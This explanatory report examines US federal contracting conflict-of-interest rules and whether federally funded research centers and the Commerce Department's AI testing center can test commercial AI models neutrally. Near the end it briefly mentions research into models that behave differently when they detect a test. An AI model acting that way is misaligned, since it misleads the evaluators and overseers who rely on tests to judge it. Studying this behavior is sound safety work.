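# Organizational conflict-of-interest rules and the neutrality of research centers testing commercial AI

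## What are these research centers, and who tests commercial AI for the US government?

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that a US federal agency pays for and a university, nonprofit or company runs under a long-term contract. There are about forty, including Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists built the first atomic bombs, and the Lincoln Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which grew out of work on radar and air defense. In the past few years, some of these centers have begun helping the government examine commercial AI models, for instance to find out whether a chatbot would help someone build a nuclear weapon.

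The government can also do this testing itself, through a small Commerce Department center staffed mainly by public employees. Either way, the tester is judging the product of a rich company that wants a good result. Federal contracting rules hold FFRDCs to an unusually strict duty of neutrality, which looks like a reason to prefer them. But the national laboratories also sign research agreements with the AI companies whose models they may test, and the core of the FFRDC rules dates from 1990, long before companies sold AI chatbots.

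### What makes a center an FFRDC

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for US government contracts, defines these centers in *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (FFRDCs). An FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research or development need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. To do that, it gets more access than an ordinary contractor would to the government's staff and facilities, and to confidential information that belongs to agencies or their suppliers. In exchange, it must work in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", stay free of organizational conflicts of interest (other interests or relationships that could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage), and disclose its affairs fully to the agency.

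The centers have this duty because of the access they receive. When engineers at a center compare two companies' missile designs for the Air Force, they see drawings that neither company would show a rival. The companies will share those drawings more readily if the center has no missile of its own to sell. Testing an AI model before its release is similar, since the developer is giving the center access to a valuable product that competitors would like to reverse-engineer.

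Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, an agency must make sure that existing sources cannot effectively meet its need before it creates an FFRDC, and the head of the agency must approve. The agency must also have enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work objectively. This last condition is important for AI because an agency with nobody who understands model evaluations would have to take a center's findings on trust.

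Each center involves three roles. The sponsor is the agency that funds the center and oversees its use. The operator is the organization that runs it under contract. The parent organization is the larger body, or group of owners, that the operator belongs to, and it may have other business.

The Energy Department sponsors Los Alamos through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Triad National Security, a company formed to run the laboratory, has operated it since 2018. Triad's owners are the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle Memorial Institute, a large research nonprofit. All three have grants, patents and industrial partners unrelated to Los Alamos, so a conflict of interest could arise through the owners even if nobody at the laboratory had one.

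The National Security Engineering Center has a simpler structure. Its staff study and advise on military systems, and it has no reactors or accelerators. The Defense Department sponsors it, and the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit, operates it. MITRE also runs centers for civilian agencies, including one for aviation. MITRE is also the engineering center's parent, and the center is one of its units. The Federal Acquisition Regulation allows this as long as the unit is identifiably separate. It also allows an industrial firm to be the parent, as when a Honeywell subsidiary took over Sandia National Laboratories in 2017.

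The wording of these rules is changing, but so far their substance is not. The whole FAR is being rewritten, and in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 35*, Koses (2025) told contracting staff at the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, to follow a new text that moves the FFRDC policies from section 35.017 to subpart 35.4. The old and new versions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025) contain the same special access and duties, but the new one is in plainer English. Sponsoring agreements still run for at most five years at a time, and the agency head still decides whether to continue. On September 18, 2026, the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, began formal rulemaking that would make the new text permanent. It gave no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round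 of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

### Contractor-run and federally run laboratories

Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, and all 16 are FFRDCs. Federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which works largely on fossil fuels.

The national laboratories fall into more than one legal category, and the safeguards on a researcher's independence depend on whether she works for a contractor or the federal government. A physicist at Los Alamos works for Triad, the contractor that runs the laboratory. The ethics statutes for federal employees mostly do not apply to her, and her neutrality depends on her employer's contract and policies. A chemist at the National Energy Technology Laboratory is a federal employee, so those statutes apply to him directly, and his chain of command runs up to the Secretary of Energy.

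### CAISSI, the in-government institute

The Commerce Department's AI testing center has had three names since the Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name fits President Trump's order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

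CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute and a laboratory run by federal staff. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called CAISSI an independent division of the department, but that may overstate its independence, since the head of NIST is also CAISSI's acting director. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

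CAISI can test models before their public release, which few outsiders can do. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier ones. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model is able to do, including things it might otherwise refuse to do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

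All of this is voluntary. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) takes part because it has agreed to.

### Who tests frontier models in late 2026

In the May announcement, NIST presented the center as industry's main government contact for testing. Less than a month later, President Trump put other agencies in charge of an important part of that work. His Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's signals intelligence agency), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyberattack and cyberdefense abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such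 a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. NIST has only a consulting role.

It is hard to know how this works in practice. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it on September 10. The Congressional Research Service had already pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order left it unclear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmark.

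NIST also launched the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026, a platform that grades models in select areas using data that developers do not otherwise have, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. CAISSI works with private companies, including Scale AI, which builds tests for government and business. Scale has a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the center, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share research work and its results. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the first product is a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The government chose the subject, and Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the test. Meta, itself an AI developer, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in June 2025, so a test produced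 with a government partner can still come partly from a company that an AI developer partly owns.

The national laboratories play a supporting part, mostly where the dangerous knowledge is secret. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government who advise on national security risks from AI. When the AI Safety Institute set it up in November 2024, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories were among the founding members. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the NNSA had been assessing its Claude models for nuclear risks since the previous year, and that the company had worked with the NNSA and the laboratories on a filter for worrying conversations about nuclear technology. It makes sense to ask weapons scientists, because few other people can tell whether a model's answer about a warhead is right, and even fewer are allowed to discuss it.

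But no public document makes the laboratories the government's lead testers. The June executive order does not name the Energy Department. A presidential memorandum signed three days later gives the Energy Secretary, along with defense and intelligence officials, a role in working with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this work could include joint testing. Some of the laboratories' testing is classified, so the public record may well understate it.

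On that record, the laboratories are far more visible as users of AI than as testers of it. The Genesis Mission, a federal program to do science with AI, "unites 15 federal agencies with industry, academia," and the Energy Department's laboratories, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of its projects, in fields such as fusion and nuclear fuel (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). In October 2026, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the program's consortium, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026). The developers are therefore supplying a program that includes laboratories that might test their products, though this doesn't show that any laboratory has softened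 a test.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department designate qualified FFRDCs as third-party assessors, with candidates including Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's National Security Engineering Center. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The paper objects that under the June order the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It argues that because sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, these centers do not depend on developers' money and have no stake in the outcome. That may be true of the centers it names, but FFRDC status does not guarantee it, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation provides for "nonsponsors", in or outside the government, that pay an FFRDC for specific work. Whether an AI company can be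 a nonsponsor depends on the sponsor and the agreement.

### Two kinds of independence

"Independent testing" can mean independence from developers or independence from the sponsor. A tester is independent from developers if it can choose tests, reach findings and report them without pressure from the company whose model it is testing, and independent from its sponsor if it can do so without pressure from the agency or administration that funds it.

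A research center can be independent of the government without being independent of AI companies, and vice versa. A laboratory that depended on donations from an AI company could defy any president and still be a poor judge of that company's model. A civil servant with no connection to the industry can write an honest report that a superior then withholds.

The two can also fail together. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. On its face that is a problem of independence from the sponsor. But critics in the ABC News story feared that the center might alter or mute its findings in deference to the tech industry, in which case the developers would get their way without ever contacting the testers. (Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center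 more prominence and money.)

There are six points at which either kind of independence can fail:

1. Who pays. A tester that needs a developer's fees, donated software or computing credits has a reason to keep the developer happy. A tester with a single government funder has the same problem with that funder, and a very small budget makes free help from industry harder to refuse.

2. What the tester owns or sells. This includes patents, shares, products built on a developer's model, and the other business of a parent organization. It is the main concern of the conflict-of-interest rules for contractors.

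3. Who its staff are. Good evaluators are scarce, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or might like to. Staff whose jobs depend on the administration face a different pressure.

4. Who grants access to models. While testing is voluntary, a developer can decline, delay, or offer a weaker version than the one it uses itself. The June order expressly rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. An agency can also be the gatekeeper, if it controls which testers get the models that developers have supplied.

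5. Who controls publication. A developer may have a contractual right to review a report or to keep parts of it confidential, and a sponsor may classify the report or simply not release it. The early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

6. Who can remove its leaders. CAISSI got a new director in April 2026 and lost him within days, because the government fired him. The director of an FFRDC works for the operator, which puts one employer between that person and the administration. But the operator wants its contract renewed, and the head of the sponsoring agency makes that decision.

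## What do the conflict-of-interest rules demand of an organization that runs a research center?

An organization that operates a research center must follow the general conflict-of-interest rules for federal contractors, the extra duties of running an FFRDC, and any requirements its sponsoring agency has added. These rules mainly cover financial interests, such as what the operator or its parent owns, sells or hopes to sell. They do little about other ways a tester can lose its independence, such as a developer controlling access to the models it tests.

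### The rules for contractors in general

The general rules are in subpart 9.5 of the FAR, and Part 2 defines an organizational conflict of interest. A contractor has one if its other activities or relationships make it unable, or potentially unable, to give the government impartial help or advice, if its objectivity in doing the work "is or might be" impaired, or if it has an unfair competitive advantage. An agency can therefore find a conflict without showing that anyone biased a report.

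The contracting officer, the agency official who signs the contract, must look for possible conflicts as early as she can, and avoid, neutralize or mitigate the significant ones before she awards the work. She can avoid a conflict by choosing another contractor or by writing the task so that it requires no subjective judgment. She can neutralize one by barring the contractor from related contracts for a set period. She can mitigate one by letting the contractor go ahead under safeguards that reduce the risk, usually set out in a written plan.

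If none of this is practical, section 9.503 lets the agency waive the rules. The request must be in writing and set out the extent of the conflict. The agency head, or a designee no lower than the head of the contracting office, must then determine that applying the rule would not be in the government's interest. A waiver doesn't require anyone to find that the contractor will be objective.

Section 9.505-3 comes closest to describing a tester. It bars an agency from hiring a contractor to evaluate offers for products or services if the contractor would be judging its own offers or a competitor's, unless there are proper safeguards. An obvious AI example is a company that sells a chatbot and also grades chatbots for the government. A research center's problem is usually different, because it has no chatbot to sell but its parent may be taking money from a company that does. If the sponsor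 only wants to know whether a model is dangerous and isn't considering a purchase, there are no offers to evaluate. Much AI safety testing may therefore fall outside this section, which leaves the agency to rely on the general definition.

Subpart 9.5 has barely changed since the 1960s, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, so much of the guidance on conflicts comes from decisions on bid protests. These are complaints by companies that lost, or expect to lose, a government contract. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, hears many of them and issues recommendations, which agencies nearly always follow.

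The GAO set out the usual three types of conflict in 1995, in a protest by the insurer Aetna and another bidder over a contract for military health care. A consulting firm that had helped the Defense Department evaluate the bids belonged to the same corporate group as a subcontractor on the winning bid. The GAO upheld the protest. Because the consulting firm itself was not a bidder, the case is a useful precedent for research centers whose parent organizations have other business interests.

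*Unequal access to information* arises when a contractor learns something nonpublic while working for the government and could use it to win a later contract. A center that tests several companies' unreleased models would have plenty of such information.

*Biased ground rules* are a risk when a contractor helps set the terms of a competition that it or an affiliate might enter. If a center writes the benchmark that an agency will use to choose an AI supplier, the center's parent should not take part in any bid. The bias can be unintentional, since people tend to write requirements around the technology they know.

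*Impaired objectivity* is the type of conflict that matters most for testing. It arises when a contractor's judgment could affect its own financial interests, for instance when it evaluates its own work or that of a company it has a relationship with.

The GAO requires an allegation of any of these conflicts to rest on "hard facts" rather than suspicion. The facts must show that the conflicting interest exists, but not that it changed the result. A research contract between the center's parent and the company whose AI the center was testing would meet this standard, but a rival developer's complaint about the center's friendly tone would not.

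### What the FFRDC rules add

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires an FFRDC to be free of organizational conflicts of interest. It does not mention neutralizing or mitigating a conflict, and it has no waiver procedure of its own. Read literally, it would forbid an FFRDC to have even a conflict that an ordinary contractor could manage with a mitigation plan.

Agencies can hardly apply it that literally, because a large research university has hundreds of industrial partners, many of which want something from the government. The more workable reading is that a center must be free of unaddressed conflicts, so the methods of subpart 9.5 would apply again. But the regulation doesn't settle whether that reading is correct, and it gives no guidance on how much of a parent's business counts as the center's own.

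The section requires a center to be at least an identifiably separate unit of its parent, so a sponsor can more easily see who did the work and where the money went. But it does not require a separate board, separate computer systems or a director whom the parent can't dismiss, so a unit can be separate on the organization chart and still answer to an executive who is trying to win business from an AI company.

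The disclosure duty also has a gap. The policy section requires the center to disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation's list of what a sponsor must ensure when it sets up a center covers only the center's affairs "(as an FFRDC)". A parent's private research contract arguably falls outside that wording. A sponsor that wants to know about such contracts would be wise to require their disclosure in its agreement with the operator. Neither provision requires anyone to publish what is disclosed to the agency.

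Before it extends an agreement, the sponsor must review the center. The review should cover the center's objectivity and independence, its efficiency, its expertise and its familiarity with the sponsor's needs. Familiarity can conflict with independence, because a center gains it by working closely with its sponsor for decades, which can make it more reluctant to disappoint the sponsor. The review also gives the sponsor an occasion, at least once every five years, to check the center's independence from developers by asking which AI companies its parent organization is working with.

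The overhauled version, subpart 35.4, keeps these duties but is stricter about competition. The old text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation said it was "not the Government's intent" that a center use its privileged access to compete with the private sector, and the new text prohibits this outright. It contains no new definition of a conflict, no test for when a parent organization's interests count, and no added penalty.

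### What the Defense and Energy departments add

The Defense Department may not fund a defense FFRDC if a member of the center's board of directors or trustees also serves on the board of a profit-making company under contract to the department, unless the center has a conflict-of-interest policy for board members that the department has approved. This rule is in the department's supplement to the FAR, and its current wording took effect on February 1, 2026, with the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. (The Defense Department now also uses the name Department of War.)

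Congress first put this restriction in the defense spending law for fiscal year 1992 and has repeated it since. It could apply to a MITRE trustee who joined the board of an AI company with a defense contract, but would not apply to one who owned shares in the company, advised it for a fee or had just left its staff. Nor would it apply if the company had no defense contract, even if the center was testing its model. With an approved policy in place, the trustee could keep both seats, so the protection depends on what the policy requires, for example whether she must leave the room when the company's model comes up or only fill in a form.

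Major weapons programs have much stricter rules. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* requires officials to get engineering advice on these programs from FFRDCs or other sources independent of the program's contractor. A company that gives systems engineering and technical assistance on a program, and any affiliate of that company, generally can't help build the weapon. This ban "cannot be waived", although the head of the contracting office can make an exception if the department needs the company's expertise and the company can still give unbiased advice.

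The weapons rules treat FFRDCs as part of the solution to conflicts of interest, which fits the case for using them to test AI. But the rules apply to major acquisition programs, which would not normally include a safety test of a commercial chatbot. Even these rules make an exception for scarce expertise, which is a warning for AI testing because very few people can evaluate frontier models.

For the same programs, when a contracting officer and a contractor agree on a plan to mitigate a conflict, the officer must write the approved plan into the contract, so a contractor that breaks the plan also breaks the contract. If the contractor can't mitigate the conflict effectively, the officer must resolve it another way, choose another company or request a waiver. The supplement also discourages unnecessary restrictions on who may bid, because the department wants to keep its access to experienced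 contractors.

The Energy Department, which sponsors most of the laboratories that might test AI, uses contract clause 952.209-72. Its stated purpose is to ensure that a contractor's financial, contractual, organizational or other interests don't bias its work, and that the work doesn't give it an unfair advantage. The August 2009 version closes part of the gap in the FFRDC rules by also covering the contractor's affiliates, meaning organizations that control it, that it controls, or that have a common owner with it.

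Under that version, a contractor must immediately disclose in writing any change in the facts it reported before the award. If a laboratory's parent signs a contract with an AI developer in the third year, for example, the contractor can't rely on having declared no conflict in the first. If the operator knew of a conflict and hid it, the department may end the contract for default and bar the operator from related work. The clause also allows the contracting officer to grant a waiver when that is in the government's best interests. The department's supplement has long required contracting officers to add limits on dealings between a laboratory and its parent, including limits on the parent's access to the site and to technical information. The clause can differ between contracts, and each operator is subject to the version in its own.

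### Which rules are in force in December 2026

Two versions of the FAR are in use. The older text is still codified, but many agencies have issued deviations, which are standing instructions to use the overhauled text instead. Defense contracting officers switched to the new Part 9 on February 17, 2026. Their supplement still refers them to subpart 9.5 and the waiver in section 9.503, so the overhaul has so far kept the general conflict rules.

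It is less clear which conflict rules apply at the Energy and Commerce departments. The government's list of deviations, *FAR Overhaul*, showed 25 agencies using the new Part 9 in mid-2026, but neither of these departments. Yet Wiley wrote in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) that virtually all agencies had adopted the overhaul's deviations. The list may be out of date. If it is right, contracting officers for the national laboratories are still using the codified conflict rules. The definition of a conflict probably hasn't changed either, since according to Wiley's *Decoding the FAR Rewrite*, the FAR Council did not intend to apply the new Part 2, which contains the definitions, as a whole before formal rulemaking.

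That rulemaking is well advanced but unfinished. In June 2026, the White House budget office announced the first of three batches of proposed rules (OMB, 2026). The second batch, in September, covered the general conflict rules in Part 9 and the FFRDC rules. The public had until October 19 to comment, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, and the council had by then started eight of its twelve planned rulemakings. On October 1, Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported that the procurement official Kevin Rhodes was staying on in a limited role to help finish the overhaul.

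A separate and more ambitious attempt to rewrite the conflict rules seems to have stalled. In the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act of December 2022, Congress told the FAR Council to provide clearer definitions, examples and standard contract clauses. The council had proposed similar changes in 2011 but never finished them, and it withdrew that proposal in 2021, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025). It released the new proposal, FAR Case 2023-006, on January 15, 2025. Five days later President Trump ordered a freeze on pending regulations, which made the proposal subject to further review, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Proposes Substantial Changes to OCI Regulations* (2025).

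The proposal would have moved the conflict rules into Part 3. But the law firm Schwabe (2025) noted that the council left them out of the overhauled Part 3 it issued that September and promised to deal with them in a different rulemaking. A regulatory agenda in the Federal Register (2025) still listed the case later that month. In June 2026 the council proposed a permanent Part 3 with changes that Wiley called primarily stylistic. None of these steps made the 2025 proposal a rule, so operators can't yet rely on it, nor can sponsors enforce it.

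*Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a Federal Register notice, is the most detailed official statement of where the rules may go. Its definition of impaired objectivity covers the financial or other interests of both the contractor and its affiliates. Bidders would have to disclose conflicts in standard wording, and the contracting officer could name particular clients or industries of concern. For an AI testing contract, the officer could list the frontier developers. Contractors would also have to report new conflicts promptly after the award, and any agreed mitigation plan would become part of the contract. The FAR currently has no standard clauses for these conflicts, so the protection depends on what each agency writes.

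The proposal is looser in another respect. Case law now requires a contracting officer to determine that a conflict has been adequately mitigated or obtain a waiver from a more senior official. The proposal would let the officer accept the risk of impaired objectivity if the risk is manageable and the expected benefit outweighs it. The officer should normally combine this with mitigation, and an agency could require approval from someone more senior. The council presented this as part of a more flexible, risk-based approach to conflicts. It would be easy to misuse in AI testing, since a sponsor could almost always argue that nobody else had the expertise.

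### An example: a $20 million research contract

Suppose a university runs an FFRDC for the Defense Department. The university's computer science department also has a four-year, $20 million contract to do research for an AI developer. The Defense Department asks the center to find out whether that developer's newest model would help a beginner make a nerve agent. Nobody at the center works on the research contract.

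The university has an impaired-objectivity problem because it earns $5 million a year from the company whose product its center is judging, and it would like the company to renew. Subpart 9.5 sets no amount at which an outside interest becomes a conflict. The $5 million would be only 0.25% of the income of a university that takes in $2 billion, but it could be most of the lead professor's budget.

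An organization's conflict of interest can affect a center's tests even if nobody falsifies a result. The testers must decide how many attempts to give the model, whether a partly correct recipe counts as help, and whether to describe a failure as serious. If the center's director knows that the university president is having dinner with the developer next week, he may settle a few of those close calls in the company's favor, perhaps without noticing.

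A ground-rules problem arises if the center's test becomes a standard for government purchases. If the Defense Department used the center's benchmark to compare bids for a model, and the university were a subcontractor on the developer's bid, the university would have helped set the criteria for awarding a contract from which it stood to earn money. The ban on competing for most federal contracts applies to the center but not to its parent university. If the developer bid without the university, this would no longer be a classic ground-rules case, because the university would earn nothing from the contract. Its wish to please a customer would still be a reason to doubt its objectivity.

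Unequal access to information is also a problem. The center holds secret test questions and perhaps unreleased models from the developer's rivals. If these reached the computer science department, the university and the developer could use them in a joint bid. Even if they weren't bidding for a federal contract, the developer could train its model on the questions and make the test worthless. The three types of conflict don't really cover that harm, so the sponsor would need confidentiality terms as well.

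The available measures deal with these problems very unevenly:

| Measure | Unequal access | Biased ground rules | Impaired objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall between the center and the research team | Removes most of the risk if it holds | Little effect | Little effect |
| Recusal of people with a personal stake | Some help | Some help | Removes the personal stake but not the university's |
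| Ban on the university joining later bids | Removes the advantage in those bids | Removes the risk while the ban lasts | Little effect |
| Second test by an unconnected body | No effect | Helps if it also reviews the benchmark | May expose a skewed result |
| Waiver | Leaves the risk | Leaves the risk | Leaves the risk |

A firewall is a set of barriers that keeps information from moving between two parts of an organization. Here it would mean separate staff, separate computer systems and a rule against discussing the test with the professor's team. A firewall works well against unequal access to information. But the director doesn't need secret information to know that the developer is a valued customer, because the university probably announced the contract in a press release. In the Aetna decision, the GAO considered such a wall virtually irrelevant to impaired objectivity. The conflict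 belongs to the organization, which employs the people on both sides of the wall.

Recusal goes a little further than that. Center staff who consult for the developer or own its shares would stay off the test, and university executives who manage the research contract would have no say over the center's report, budget or promotions. Recusal matters most for the executives, since any pressure on the center would come through them. But the university's president is responsible for both the center and the research income, and she can't recuse herself from the university's finances.

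If the whole center steps aside, its conflict disappears. The sponsor can send the test to another FFRDC or have its own staff do it, but it loses the center's expertise, and the substitute may have a research contract with the same company. To keep that expertise, the sponsor could let the center run the test and have an unconnected body choose a sample of it to repeat. The center would then know that somebody might catch an overly generous interpretation of the results. Writing fixed scoring rules before the test would also leave less room for judgment, although a test for dangerous chemistry will always require some.

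A waiver changes only whether the arrangement is lawful. The developer is still paying the university, and the director still knows it. A waiver also might not be enough. Section 9.503 lets an agency waive the rules of "this subpart", meaning 9.5, but the duty of an FFRDC to be free of conflicts is in a different part of the FAR. So an agency that wanted to leave the university's conflict in place might also need a deviation from the FFRDC rules. It would probably avoid the question by deciding that mitigation had removed the conflict.

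Even with a firewall, recusals and a ban on joint bids, the university would want to keep its customer, and that is the interest most likely to affect a safety finding. Ending or transferring the research contract would remove that interest, as would giving the test to someone else.

### Who is bound, and who enforces the rules

None of these duties falls on the developer in the example, which signed a research contract with a university and supplied a model for testing. If the developer doubled the research budget during the test, the university might have to report the change, depending on its contract with the sponsor, but the developer would not. A developer with its own federal contracts has conflict-of-interest duties under them, but those duties concern its work for the government and don't limit the research it pays for elsewhere.

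The operator owes its duties to the sponsoring agency, which decides whether to enforce them. The agency's contracting officer can insist on a mitigation plan, move the work or, in a serious case, end the contract. If the problem is one AI test at a national laboratory, a threat to move the test is much more credible than a threat to end the contract, which is hard to make because the agency would need a new operator for thousands of staff and perhaps part of the nuclear weapons program.

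Bid protests help to expose conflicts of interest among ordinary contractors, because a losing company has a motive to look for them and a forum in which to complain. Protests are less likely to help with an FFRDC, because its sponsor usually gives it a task under an existing agreement, without a competition, so there is no losing bidder. A member of the public who distrusted the test could not file a protest, and might never learn that the research contract existed.

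The agency's control over enforcement also connects the two kinds of independence. If the administration wants a quick and favorable result for an AI company, the officials who could object to the university's conflict or waive it all work for that administration. One partial check comes from outside the sponsoring agency. If an operator knowingly lies about a conflict to get paid, the Justice Department can sue it under the False Claims Act, and a whistleblower can start the case. But an operator that disclosed the $20 million contract and got permission to continue would face little risk under that law, because it penalizes lying about the conflict.

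## What does the ban on competing with industry prevent?

An FFRDC generally may not bid against companies for federal contracts. The ban is meant to keep a center from using its special access to beat the companies whose secrets it has seen. It also helps with neutrality, because a tester with no AI model to sell has little to gain from failing someone else's. It does much less to prevent bias in the developer's favor, which is the bigger worry when the developer is also the tester's research partner.

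### What a center may and may not bid for

The FAR's *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires a sponsor to prohibit its center from competing with any "non-FFRDC concern" when a federal agency issues a request for proposals (a formal invitation to bid). The only exception in the FAR is for contracts to operate an FFRDC. The prohibition goes into the sponsoring agreement or the sponsoring agency's policies. For example, if the Department of Homeland Security invited bids to test chatbots for hacking skills, MITRE's National Security Engineering Center could not bid against a security company.

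A center may still answer requests for information, qualifications or capabilities, unless its sponsor restricts this. An agency planning a test can therefore ask a center what a good test would involve and what staff and equipment the center could offer. This helps an agency with little expertise of its own, although the center may well recommend a test that uses its own methods.

The rule is narrow enough that two FFRDCs may compete with each other, and a sponsor may still give its own center a task without inviting bids. The rule covers only federal requests for proposals, so it does not apply to a contract offered by an AI company or a state government, though the sponsor may forbid such work.

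The version in *FAR Overhaul*, which has applied to defense centers since February 2026, is a little broader. It bars a center from competing with non-FFRDCs for "Federal contracts", which seems to include contracts that agencies award through sealed bids or requests for quotations.

The overhaul also changed the wording on outside customers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation used to let a center do work for "other than the sponsoring agency" if the private sector could not otherwise provide it. The new text keeps that condition but says "agencies other than its sponsor." It also drops profit-making organizations from the list of possible nonsponsors. The list only gives examples, and the definition of a nonsponsor hasn't changed, so the new wording probably doesn't bar a center from working for OpenAI, but a center that wanted to would have less text to rely on. The wording may change again,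 since the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the proposed permanent rules go further than the interim text.

Neither version requires the ban to cover the parent organization's other business. The FAR contains no explanation for this, but an obvious practical reason is that few universities would agree to run a laboratory if they had to give up the federal research money they win in their own name. The University of California, which co-owns the operator of Los Alamos, wins a great deal of it. The drawback of this limit is that one part of an organization can test AI models for the government while another bids to sell it AI services, and only the general conflict-of-interest rules address this.

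### The exception for three defense laboratories

The Department of War's supplement to the FAR relaxes the ban for three centers that function mainly as research laboratories: Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Center for Communications and Computing, which the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses operates. They may respond to solicitations for programs that promote the research, development, demonstration or transfer of technology. The exception comes from a 1994 law.

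The exception makes sense for a laboratory because agencies award a lot of research money through open calls. Under it, Lincoln Laboratory could compete with a private evaluator for money to develop a new AI testing method. If the laboratory won, it would have some stake in that method's success, though it would still have no chatbot to sell.

The National Security Engineering Center isn't on the list. The Federation of American Scientists suggested both it and Lincoln Laboratory as possible assessors of frontier models, but only Lincoln Laboratory could enter such a contest.

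### The Energy Department's own test

Work for outside customers also must not put a national laboratory "in direct competition with the domestic private sector". Two Department of Energy orders, both approved on August 5, 2026, contain this restriction. *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) covers work for other federal agencies, and *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) covers work for companies and other customers.

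Part of the legal basis is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which authorizes the department to do research for outsiders when private facilities or laboratories are inadequate. Orders from other agencies usually also come under the Economy Act of 1932, which requires the ordering agency to decide that a company couldn't provide the service as conveniently or cheaply.

A test of whether a chatbot gives accurate advice on warhead design would easily satisfy all these conditions, because no private laboratory sells such a test. A test of whether a model can break into a corporate network is harder to justify, because companies sell tests of that kind. Neither order defines "direct competition", so the official who reviews the project must decide what counts.

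That official must be a federal employee. She has to certify in writing that the work passes the test, and under the Department of Energy's order she can't delegate the decision to a contractor. The agency requesting the work must also state that, to the best of its knowledge, the laboratory will not compete with companies.

The department can, however, approve a "master scope of work", which describes a category of projects in advance. The laboratory's operator decides whether a new project fits the description and, if it does, relies on the original certification. Federal officials can review the decision, and classified work needs special approval. But if the department approved a master scope for AI evaluation when few companies offered such evaluations, a laboratory might still be accepting projects under it after private evaluators had become able to do the same work.

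The Energy Department restricts bidding more than the FAR does. A laboratory may not compete head-to-head for another agency's contract, even as a team member or subcontractor. Los Alamos therefore couldn't join a developer's bid to supply a model to the Defense Department. This does protect neutrality, because a laboratory that shared in the contract would want the model to look safe. A standard clause in the laboratories' contracts, reproduced by FindLaw, extends the restriction to solicitations from non-federal organizations. If Anthropic invited bids for an outside test of Claude, a laboratory could not bid against a private evaluator.

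Laboratories may respond to general research announcements, in which reviewers judge proposals on scientific merit and the agency isn't looking for a specific system. A laboratory could seek money this way to study why some models behave differently when they detect a test, but it couldn't compete this way for a contract to build an agency's testing platform.

### How the ban supports neutrality

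The Federal Acquisition Regulation links the ban to the center's privileged information and its access to government equipment and property. As with the missile drawings, a center with no rival product is easier to trust with an unreleased model. Because AI testing is voluntary, developers could refuse to work with a center that had a rival product.

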